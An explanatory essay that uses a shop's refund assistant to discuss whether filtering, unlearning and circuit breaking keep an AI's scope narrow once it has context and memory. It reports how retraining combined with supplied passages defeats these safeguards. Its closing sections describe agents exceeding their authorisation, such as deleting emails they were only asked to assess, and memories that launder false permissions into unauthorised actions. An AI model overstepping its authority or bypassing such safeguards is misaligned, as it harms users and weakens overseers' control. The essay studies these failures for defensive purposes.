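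Filtering has also worked for medicine, the subject that worries the shop. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. To reach the unfiltered model's level, it needed 13 times as much medical text as a model unlearned with RMU. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added gradient ascent on the unwanted subject during training. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to recover as one trained with filtering alone.

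Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific knowledge, but not habits. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a small model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and it was more susceptible to prompts containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small share of documents but can learn a general style of response from almost any text. If so, filtering the data could not make the refund assistant unable to approve a €900 refund.

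### The open-book test

The experiments so far show how hard it is to put a missing subject into a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the models could use information about the filtered subject when it appeared in the context. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on the subject, and asked for questions that would be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The models answered the questions without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

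EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, reports in its article *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. The small gap may remain because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with information from its training. The first premise of the erosion argument therefore holds for these models, at least for finding facts in a passage.

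When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models largely failed even when the context contained the answer. A passage about the forbidden subject triggers the circuit breaker just as a question does.

Filtering withstands a good deal of retraining, but it fails when a passage in the context supplies the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking protects against such a passage, but retraining defeats it. None of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with a passage, probably because retraining removes the circuit breaker and the passage then supplies what the model lacks.

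A shop could create the same combination by accident. If retraining on Wikipedia articles is enough to disable circuit breaking, retraining on refund conversations might be too, and the leaflets in the assistant's memory would then supply the medical facts. This is an inference, because the combined attack used papers on the forbidden subject rather than harmless text.

The open-book test was also easier than ordinary use. EleutherAI compares it to a search system with perfect retrieval, because the model always received the right abstract, with nothing irrelevant or contradictory around it.

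Merely mentioning the subject does not seem to be enough. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions without any passage. The models reused medical words from the questions but nearly always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A customer who only names a medicine would therefore give such a model very little to work with. Neither experiment shows how much explanation a model needs beyond the bare term.

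### Unlearned models that cannot read about the subject

O'Brien and colleagues count it as a success when a model cannot use the abstract. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) treat the same inability as a defect in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, which deals with harmless but protected content, such as personal records. A company may have to delete a customer's details from a model's weights, but the model should still be able to use those details when the customer provides them. The paper calls this ability contextual utility.

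Researchers made two models, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B, forget some of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then asked about those authors with and without a passage containing the answer. All six unlearning methods reduced contextual utility, the models' ability to use an answer supplied in the prompt, although one method barely affected Qwen. On Gemma, RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced it almost to zero. When the prompt contained the answer to a question about one author, the RMU model repeated a single syllable over and over. It still did well on questions outside the forgotten set, so unlearning had not damaged it generally, the way it had damaged the collapsed version of Yi-6B.

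Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to the way these methods penalise the forgotten text. The penalty is meant to stop recall, but it also affects how the model processes the same words when they appear in a prompt. Their remedy adds a third term to the usual training objective, next to the terms for forgetting and keeping:

$$\frac{\lambda_c}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c)\,\in\,S} D\big(P_\theta(c, q),\ P_{\theta_0}(c, q)\big).$$

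Here $S$ is a set of questions $q$ about the forgotten material, each with a passage $c$ that answers it. The constant $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of the term. $P_\theta(c, q)$ is the next-token probabilities of the model in training, given the passage and the question, and $P_{\theta_0}(c, q)$ is those of the original model. $D$ measures the difference between them, as it does in distillation. The term trains the model to answer as it did before unlearning whenever the passage is present, while the forgetting term still discourages recall without it.

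The researchers applied the remedy to RMU and two other methods: NPO, which trains the model away from its old answers, and UNDIAL, which trains it towards altered ones. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers wanted the model to score low without the passage and high with it, whereas a firmly restricted model would score low in every column.

| Model and method | No passage | With passage | No passage, after remedy | With passage, after remedy |
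|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The remedy almost completely restored the RMU models' use of the passage and hardly affected what they could recall without it. With NPO, the drawback was that both models also recalled slightly more without the passage. Longer passages and passages with conflicting statements lowered the scores. The study did not cover long conversations or collections of several documents, which would be closer to an assistant's memory.

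These results contradict one step in Shumailov and colleagues' ununlearning argument, that no unlearning method can do better than a model that never saw the material. When the context contains a passage on the subject, RMU and circuit breaking do better than such a model because they disrupt the processing of the subject instead of reproducing the behavior of a model that never learned it. However, both are easy to undo by retraining. The disruption also depends on the model recognizing that the passage is about the forbidden subject. In the examples that Peng and colleagues print, the passages name the forgotten authors, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that a user can describe a forbidden concept under another name.

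### A firm restriction or a usable assistant

The refund assistant needs to read some of the leaflets. Suppose a customer says that a bottle of vitamins is mislabelled and pastes in the manufacturer's leaflet, which gives a different strength from the label. The assistant has to compare the two to settle the claim, so it can't do its job if it produces nonsense whenever it reads about tablets. But an assistant that can read the leaflet could also use it to tell the customer how many tablets are safe to take.

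Both cases use the same passage and differ only in the question, so removing or blocking the whole subject can't permit one use and prevent the other. The shop needs a control that depends on the request, such as training the assistant to refuse dosage questions.

Filtering may make such refusals easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused general questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. By the same logic, the model should be worse at distinguishing one medical topic from another,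 and in their tests the filtered models' activations did distinguish neurology from infectious disease less well. Such refusals might be too blunt for a shop that wants its assistant to discuss vitamin labels but not medicines. The health questions came without passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would still refuse with a leaflet in its context.

Another option is to control who can supply the passages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and connect it to a filtered model only for trusted users. The shop could then let staff consult leaflets through the assistant, while the customers' version has no access to them. This works only if the filtered model can still use what it reads, so contextual utility is an advantage here. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language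 Models* (2026) describes a related technique that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights from the public model and keep a complete version for trusted users.

Some products depend on that ability even more directly. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model that has unlearned a subject to play a beginner, and an AI coach teaches it over several rounds of dialogue. This works only if the model can learn the removed subject from the conversation.

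### Whether the person supplying the passage already has the information

If a person has to put the information into the context, they already have it, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a person who could connect a search tool to the model could also use the tool without the model.

This reply is good when someone pastes in a short passage and asks for a fact it states. A customer who pastes in a leaflet and asks for the maximum dose learns nothing that wasn't in the leaflet. The reply is weaker when the model has to combine many documents or explain a text the person couldn't follow. The open-book questions can't measure how much a model adds in such cases, because they were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract.

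Persistent memory weakens the reply further, because the person who supplies a passage may not be the person who benefits from it. One customer pastes in a leaflet in March, and in August the assistant uses it to answer another customer who has never seen it. The second customer may also be taking a different product with a similar name, a mismatch the first customer would probably have noticed.

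The reply also assumes that the danger lies in access to secret information. That is reasonable for the knowledge WMDP is meant to represent, but the leaflets are public. The shop does not want to give medical advice in its own name, and it would be doing so no matter who supplied the facts.

Shumailov and colleagues also ask who is responsible when a harmless addition completes a forbidden piece of knowledge. In the shop's case, the customer in March added the leaflet for a good reason, the customer in August asked an honest question, and the developer had removed the subject as promised. The shop made the decision that mattered, which was to keep the leaflet and let the assistant use it for other customers.

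### When a deployment's own records contain such passages

In the open-book test, the right passage was always there. In a real deployment, somebody has to have supplied it, and the memory has to have kept it and found it again. For a question on a subject that the model does not know, the chance of a correct answer from memory is roughly

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used correctly} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

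O'Brien and colleagues measured only the last factor, because their set-up fixed the other two at 1.

Some invented numbers show how much the first factor matters. Suppose the memory finds a stored passage 70% of the time and the assistant then uses it correctly 80% of the time. If stored leaflets contain the answers to 60% of customers' questions about the vitamins the shop sells, the assistant will answer about 34% of those questions correctly from memory. If the leaflets contain the answers to 2% of questions about prescription medicines, which the shop does not sell, the assistant will answer about 1% of them correctly.

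A refund assistant's new knowledge would therefore mostly relate to its job. Its records will contain product leaflets, safety notices, delivery rules and perhaps some consumer law, because customers and staff use these to argue about refunds, but almost nothing about astronomy. To regain broad knowledge this way, an assistant would need records on many unrelated subjects, which it might have if it worked with a whole company's email or a large document archive.

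The first factor also depends on what the assistant saves. A full transcript keeps every leaflet that a customer pasted in, while a note such as "refunded, label and leaflet gave different strengths" records the outcome of the case without any dosing instructions. If the assistant answers a dosage question from a leaflet and saves the conversation, its answer stays in memory even after somebody deletes the leaflet.

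The shop could screen text for medical content before storing it, but a simple word list would catch too much. The list that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged 98% of the papers they wanted to exclude, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged in their tests belonged to the unwanted subject. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens can do without that much harmless text, but the shop might lose many of its records of vitamin refunds, which the assistant needs for its job.

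## How far a model can learn new skills from its context

A leaflet gives the refund assistant facts, but regaining general ability would also require skills. A skill such as programming has to work on problems that aren't in anyone's records. Whether a model can learn skills from six months of notes depends on how it uses the examples and explanations it reads.

### Looking up, selecting and learning

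A model that reads "this kettle has a 24-month warranty" and repeats the figure has looked up a fact. A model that reads three refund letters and writes a fourth has probably selected a skill, because it could already write letters in hundreds of styles and the examples only showed it which one the shop uses. Suppose the shop also invents a rule that turns the product, fault and date of a return into a six-letter code for the label. A model that works out the rule from labelled examples, and then codes a return it has never seen, has learned a skill from its context.

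Selecting an existing skill and learning a new one can look identical from outside, since both start with examples and end with good answers. One way to tell them apart is to randomize the labels in the examples, because a model can't learn something new, like the shop's code, from those. When Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, performance on many classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The models had evidently taken the format and the range of possible answers from the examples and relied on their training for the rest.

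### In-context learning as inference over known tasks

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory of how a model selects a task from its prompt in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Training text comes from many unlabeled kinds of document, such as recipes, court reports and lists of translated words. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its opening. In this theory, a prompt full of examples resembles the start of a document, so the model infers the task in the same way.

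Bayes' rule describes how such a guess should change with evidence. For a task $\tau$ and examples $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

$$P(\tau \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_{i} P(e_i \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_{i} P(e_i \mid \tau')}.$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the prior, the probability the model assigns to task $\tau$ before it processes any examples, and the sum is over every task with a prior above zero.

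Suppose a task has a prior probability of 1%, and each example is four times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each example multiplies them by four. After four examples, the odds are 256 to 99, a probability of $256/355$, or about 72%.

| Examples read | Prior of 1% | Prior of one in a million | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
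| 2 | 14% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 4 | 72% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 6 | 98% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51% | 0% |

The second task starts ten thousand times less likely than the first, but ten examples are enough to make it the best guess. If a task has a prior of zero, no number of examples can raise its probability.

### What a restriction does to the inference

In these terms, a suppressed ability has a low prior and an absent one has a prior of zero. A system prompt or refusal training might make "answer questions about medicines" a very unlikely task for the refund assistant, but a few suitable examples could outweigh that low prior. This is consistent with the pruned model described earlier, in which one worked example repaired most of the damage.

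RMU seems to affect a different part of the formula. Since it scrambles the activations for the forbidden subject, an example about medicines would look about equally probable under every task. Each example would then multiply the odds by one, so even a thousand examples would not change them. That would explain why the RMU models failed even when the answer was in their context. This is only an analogy, because these experiments did not measure the probabilities an unlearned model assigns to tasks.

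The same arithmetic may explain a result from *OffTopicEval*, where accepting a single off-topic question weakened refusals more than accepting a series of on-topic ones. An assistant that answers everything and one that answers only refund requests would both answer a refund request, so a record of one hardly changes the odds of which assistant is responding. But the narrower assistant would almost never write a poem, so a record of one shifts the odds enormously toward the general assistant.

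### Tasks that training never contained

If the theory fully explained how models learn from context, an assistant whose weights lack an ability could never learn it from examples. Xie and colleagues did find this limit in small models trained on artificial text, which failed to learn from prompts whose hidden source had not occurred in training.

Training on more varied problems can help a model learn to solve new ones from examples in its context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on problems of the form $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$. The model had to infer each problem's hidden list of numbers, $w$, from examples. When training used few different lists, the model behaved as though no others existed and did badly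 on new ones. Above a certain number of lists, it solved new problems about as well as ridge regression, a standard method that works for any list.

A defender of the Bayesian theory can reply that the second model had a wider prior that covered all lists of numbers. That is fair, but it gives up the hard limit, because whether a task has a prior of zero now depends on what the model treats as a possible task. We can't determine that from a list of its training tasks. A task that never appeared whole in training may still have a small positive prior if the model can assemble it from parts, much as Shumailov and colleagues' model assembles a tiger.

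Large language models can also follow examples that contradict their training. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples per prompt. When they swapped the labels in a sentiment test, the model did poorly with a few examples, but with many it was nearly as accurate as with normal labels. It also learned to classify long lists of numbers into two groups by an arbitrary rule, and performed nearly as well as a simple standard method for that kind of data. Jin and colleagues' pruned models learned a similar task with 32 examples and much shorter lists.

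How much a model learns from its context depends on the kind of material as well as the amount. Researchers have tested whether models can translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar book. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations. A model could therefore learn more from a memory of hundreds of finished cases than from one that stores advice.

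The formula is too simple in other ways. It multiplies the examples together, so their order should not matter, but in practice the order can change a model's answers considerably. It also treats each example as separate evidence, although forty nearly identical kettle refunds give the model little more information than one. Finally, it covers only the choice of a task, and a model may recognise that the shop wants a proof or a program and still be unable to produce one.

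### What a prefix can change

Another line of theory concerns how a prefix, meaning any text placed before a request, can affect a network with fixed weights. A deployment's stored notes become part of the prefix whenever the memory returns them.

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text. At each position $i$, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see, with weights that add up to one. Let $t_i$ be that average without a prefix. Now add a prefix of one token, which contributes the vector $v$ and receives a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention. The new average is

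$$t_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\,v.$$

The prefix reduces the attention on every other token by the same proportion. It can't make the layer attend to the order number instead of the customer's name, because the ratio between their attention weights stays the same. It can only scale down the old result and add something in the direction of $v$. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes that a prefix can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but may be unable to teach a task that needs a new pattern of attention, a limit that retraining the weights does not have.

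The limit is strict only for a single layer. The prefix changes the first layer's output, so attention in later layers can change too, and a long prefix offers many vectors to choose from. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, proved that a prefix can make a transformer approximate any continuous function if its weights have a suitable form. Nobody designs commercial models to have that form, and the prefix might have to be impractically long. The theory explains why selecting a skill is easier than learning one, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what a real assistant with a full memory can learn.

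### Learning from long, unfamiliar documents

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark CL-bench to measure how well models learn from a context in realistic work. Specialists wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. A context might be the legal system of an invented country or the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The specialists made up material, altered real material, or chose subjects too obscure or recent for models to know well. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so correct answers show that a model used the context.

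The best of the ten models in the study, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. All ten date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are more useful for showing which kinds of learning are hard.

The scoring is also strict. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to count. A model that met each criterion with an independent probability of 92% would solve about $0.92^{17} \approx 24\%$ of such tasks. Real failures are not independent, but the gap between partial and complete success is still large in practice. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a similar test with pictures, found that GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning met 76.6% of the criteria but solved only 26.5% of the tasks. For a shop that worries about scope, the share of criteria met may be more relevant, because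 an assistant that works out a dose from a leaflet but forgets a required warning has still given medical advice, even though it fails the task.

Dou and colleagues point out that the knowledge in these tasks is new, but the model relies on reasoning ability it already has. Most of CL-bench therefore tests old skills on new material. The tasks closest to testing a new skill require the model to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment. The models solved about 12% of these, roughly six percentage points fewer than in the groups where the context states the rules. A shop's records are mostly finished cases with no stated rule, so learning from them would often be similarly hard.

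When models failed on CL-bench, they usually had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of a large set of the benchmark's requirements to the task or its context, usually to an explicit statement. Yet more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring part of the context, at least 60% involved misusing it, and many involved both. Twelve existing methods for handling context gave only limited gains over supplying all of it.

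Everyday records seem to be harder still. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses material such as group chats, personal archives and traces of people's behaviour, which is closer to a shop's correspondence than a manual is. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks. *MMCL-Bench* shows how much the form of the material can matter. On a small subset, GPT-5.4 solved none of the tasks without the teaching material and 37.5% with it. When the researchers rewrote the pictures as clean text, the model solved 75%, so much of its apparent failure to learn came from trouble reading the pictures.

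### Procedures that people write

Many agents can now load written procedures, which developers call skills. Each skill is a folder of instructions for one type of job, often with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent reads a short description of each folder and opens the ones that seem relevant to its task.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these folders help. They ran 87 tasks from eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and office work, with and without procedures that people had written. They tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. With the procedures, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

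For three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own procedures before it started work.

| Agent | Pass rate with no procedures | Change with human procedures | Change with its own procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

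The gains from human procedures were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that training covers mathematics and software well but leaves out much of the working practice of specialised fields. If so, the procedures taught the models things they didn't know, and did not just help them use skills they already had.

Some of the benefit comes from the scripts, however, and a script that does a calculation is a tool. In *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a test in investment management, human-written packages raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. The rise was 0.278 in portfolio construction, where the package contained a tested program for finding the best portfolio, but only 0.054 in analysing company accounts. The agents without packages also lacked the financial tools, so the comparison can't separate what agents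 learned by reading the packages from what the programs did for them.

Researchers also disagree about how general the procedures in *SkillsBench* are. Li and colleagues required them to cover a class of problems and rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that many still amount to a solution guide. Their example is a task to find the days on which certain rivers flooded. An agent that follows three of the procedures needs to learn very little, because one explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting flood days.

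### Procedures that agents write for themselves

A refund assistant's memory is mostly its own writing, so the last column of the table resembles it most closely. Li and colleagues found that runs failed because some agents never opened the procedures they had written, some put effort into writing procedures that they needed for the task itself, and some confidently wrote incorrect instructions. In *FinSkillBench*, self-written procedures made almost no difference to the average score, which was 0.371, but roughly doubled the text the models processed.

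These agents wrote their procedures before attempting the work, so the procedures could only contain what the model had already learned, including its errors. They were therefore unlikely to have added much.

By October 2026, agents that could test their procedures were doing much better. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had an agent improve a procedure over several rounds:

1. An agent attempts the task with the current procedure, and an automatic grader scores the attempt.
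2. A second agent, which runs on the same model, studies the record to find out what went wrong.
3. It writes one or two revised procedures and tests them.
4. A separate reviewer rejects any revision that changes nothing of substance, that the agent never opens, or that is unusable.
5. The second agent picks the version to build on and decides whether to continue.

The instructions for this process are also a procedure, and the system had already improved them in the same way. The model was GPT-6 Luna, and its weights never changed.

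| Procedures available | Pass rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, untested | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Improved by testing, with the original instructions | 55.9% |
| Improved by testing, with the improved instructions | 60.7% |

About two-thirds of the total gain came before the system improved its own instructions, so most of it came from trying, failing and revising. With the improved procedures, the agent passed 30.5% of its attempts at tasks it had not solved either alone or with human procedures. This comes close to acquiring a new ability without retraining, although here too the packages could contain scripts.

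The gains were uneven. The pass rate rose from 36% to 92% in mathematics, stayed at 51.4% in cybersecurity, and fell from 28.9% to 26.7% in finance. Because Tao and colleagues produced a separate procedure for each task, the results show only that an agent can get better at the task it practised. The erosion argument depends on a procedure for one task helping with another, which these results don't establish.

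The method works only where a grader can score each attempt. A shop has something like a grader for refunds, since staff correct mistakes and customers complain about them. Nobody at the shop grades the assistant's programming or its advice about medicines. A similar process running on the shop's records would therefore refine the assistant's refund procedures but have no feedback for improving its other skills.

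### Finding the right procedure

A procedure helps only if the agent finds it and recognises that it applies. Liu and colleagues tested this with 84 *SkillsBench* tasks and about 34,000 procedures collected from public sources.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored procedures, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Tailored procedures, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
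| Agent searches the public collection, no tailored procedures | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No procedures | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The best match in the public collection was seldom written for the task. Claude opened a procedure in only 16% of its attempts there, and its score rose three points. The other two models' scores fell slightly, apparently because they followed unhelpful instructions. Mixing irrelevant procedures with the tailored ones alone lowered Claude's score to 43.5%.

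An agent can recover part of the loss by rewriting what it finds to suit the task. On a different benchmark, which has no tailored procedures, searching and rewriting together raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. Rewriting helped mainly when the search had found something relevant. A refund assistant asked to write a computer program would search a memory containing kettle cases, which is closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

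### Loss of performance in long contexts

The erosion of a model's narrow scope might limit itself if a growing history also makes the model worse at using what it reads. Dou and colleagues found that the models they examined solved fewer tasks as the input grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate fell the most, by over 20 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. But longer documents may also come with harder tasks, so length may not have caused the whole decline.

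*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested models on the same short reasoning problems with increasing amounts of padding around them. Accuracy dropped well before the models reached their maximum input length. Current models handle far longer inputs than the ones tested, so the paper's figures for the size of the drop are out of date.

How an agent keeps its history can matter as much as how long the history is. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the same machine-learning or programming task up to 100 times, with a score after each attempt and a context limit of 32,000 tokens. Their baseline dropped the oldest attempts when space ran out. A version that kept a short digest of every attempt, and let the agent reopen any attempt in full, beat the baseline by 1.6% to 19.2% across all three models and both benchmarks.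 A version that kept a single running summary of the older attempts beat it by only 0.3% on average.

The agents also stored lessons from their attempts, and deleting any lesson that went unused for five attempts in a row improved results by 4.1% on average. GPT-6 Sol, which had the best scores, used about one stored lesson for every two attempts, while the weaker gpt-oss-120b used six or seven in every attempt. A capable model may therefore be less exposed to its own old lessons, at least when it selects which ones to read.

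Elaborate memory systems do not always beat simply leaving a model's earlier work in its context. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* scores systems on sequences of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with this simple approach, scoring 0.196, slightly above the 0.185 it scored inside the coding agent Claude Code.

A long context gives the shop little protection, because it would impair refund work along with everything else, and the owner would have a reason to fix the problem. The usual fix is a memory that returns a few relevant notes instead of the whole history, which keeps the context short however many records there are.

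### A deployment that records only its own work

Practice at one job tends to bring diminishing returns even within that job. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents for 12 hours on 134 tasks in which they could learn from their environment. The average score after $t$ hours fitted the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is a ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8 the fitted ceiling was 55%, with $t_{\text{mid}} = 0.8$ hours and $\beta = 0.93$. The curve gives a score of about 30% after one hour, 39% after two and 51% after twelve. Extending it to 24 hours adds only another two points. Some of the early rise must come from having time to do the work at all, so the part due to learning is smaller than the curve suggests.

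Ordinary refund records are therefore likely to make the assistant better at refunds, up to a point, but do little for its programming. In the *Continual-ARC* experiments described earlier, notes on 25 kinds of puzzle did not clearly help even with new kinds of puzzle. Refund records exercise some widely useful skills, such as comparing dates and adding up sums, but a general model already has those. A small distilled student may lack some of them, and shrinking and distillation can also damage the in-context learning ability it would need to pick them up.

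A few exceptions in the records can have more influence than their number suggests. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 refund cases and four occasions when a member of staff got help with a spreadsheet formula. In a full transcript, those four would be lost among the rest. But a memory that searches by similarity will return them when somebody asks for another formula, and leave the refunds out of the context. If writing formulas had a prior probability of 1% and each example favoured it four to one, the four examples would raise that probability to 72%. A handful of stored exceptions could therefore be enough to bring back a suppressed ability, however many ordinary cases the memory holds. If the ability were absent, the same examples would have to teach the skill itself, and four formulas would teach very little programming. Stored exceptions can also change what the assistant takes to be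 allowed without adding to its skill.

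## How stored memories widen what an agent takes to be permitted

In the fourth meaning of "regain", the agent comes to treat more actions as permitted without gaining any new skill. For example, a note about a past exception can weaken the refund assistant's €50 rule. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes among what an agent can technically do, the role its instructions assign it, and the authority it holds. On this account, an agent can have a tool without having permission to use it, and a role prompt steers the agent without setting an enforceable limit.

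### Telling a wider permission from a new ability

Explicitly authorising an action, as in the €900 example earlier, shows whether an agent could already do it. To find out whether the memory caused a change, a tester also has to vary the memory. The tester can distinguish the main cases with four runs of the same task.

| What the tester does | Memory widened the permission | Memory supplied or restored an ability | Memory made no difference |
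|---|---|---|---|
| Empties the memory and authorises the action | Acts | Fails or refuses | Acts |
| Empties the memory and makes an ordinary request | Asks first or declines | Fails or refuses | Acts |
| Keeps the memory and makes an ordinary request | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Corrects only the false permission in the memory | Asks first or declines | Acts | Acts |

The last column is there because agents often overstep even without a long history. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks that can be completed properly but also give the agent a chance to do something its user has not authorised. In one example, a user asks which emails she might delete, and the agent deletes some. Four models, each in several configurations, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Configurations that completed more tasks were no more or less likely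 to overstep, which supports treating ability and permission as separate properties. Ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an expired one left in memory, caused more overstepping than malicious text planted in the task (23.5% against 17.6% in matched pairs). Each run lasted at most 35 turns, so the study gives a starting level but doesn't show whether overstepping changes as history accumulates. A shop that tests its assistant only in the sixth month could blame the memory for overstepping that was there from the beginning.

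The test in the last row comes from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026). The researchers collected memories that wrongly recorded an action as permitted, then gave them to a second model that had to decide on a request. The second model took the unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, it did so in 1 of 390 trials. They had chosen models that made no mistakes when the memory was accurate, so the difference can be attributed to the memory. The test doesn't measure how often false permissions get into memories.

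### When a note covers more than its occasion

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues describe this kind of error using three sets of situations. Let $H$ be the interaction in which the agent learned a preference or procedure, $m$ the memory it kept, and $\pi$ the agent. Then $\text{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure really applies, $\text{sc}(m)$ is the set that the memory's wording covers, and $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ is the set in which the agent acts on the memory.

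The manager waived approvals for one afternoon during a kettle recall, so $\text{sc}(H)$ contains only refunds for recalled kettles on that afternoon. If the assistant writes "large refunds need no approval", $\text{sc}(m)$ contains every large refund. Liang and colleagues call this overgeneralising at write time. If the assistant records the condition but still applies the note to a leaking blender in August, it has overgeneralised at read time. An unwarranted action happens in a situation $x$ that is in $\text{sc}_\pi(m)$ but not in $\text{sc}(H)$. The error comes from the note's wording if $x$ is in $\text{sc}(m)$, and from the agent's reading if it isn't. A raw transcript has the same scope as the history, so any unwarranted action based on one is a reading error.

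Their minimal example shows how much damage a dropped condition can do. Suppose that acting without a check is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful everywhere else. The agent could store either of two notes:

$$m_{\text{full}} = (\text{act}, c_0), \qquad m_{\text{gist}} = (\text{act}, \cdot).$$

An agent that follows the wording exactly never does harm with the first note, but with the second it does harm whenever the situation is not $c_0$, which has probability $P(x \neq c_0)$. If recalled kettles make up 10% of the shop's large refunds, the assistant handles the other 90% wrongly. Once the recall ends, it handles all of them wrongly, even though the remembered action was correct at the time. Checking whether the waiver really happened would not catch the problem.

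### Waived confirmations

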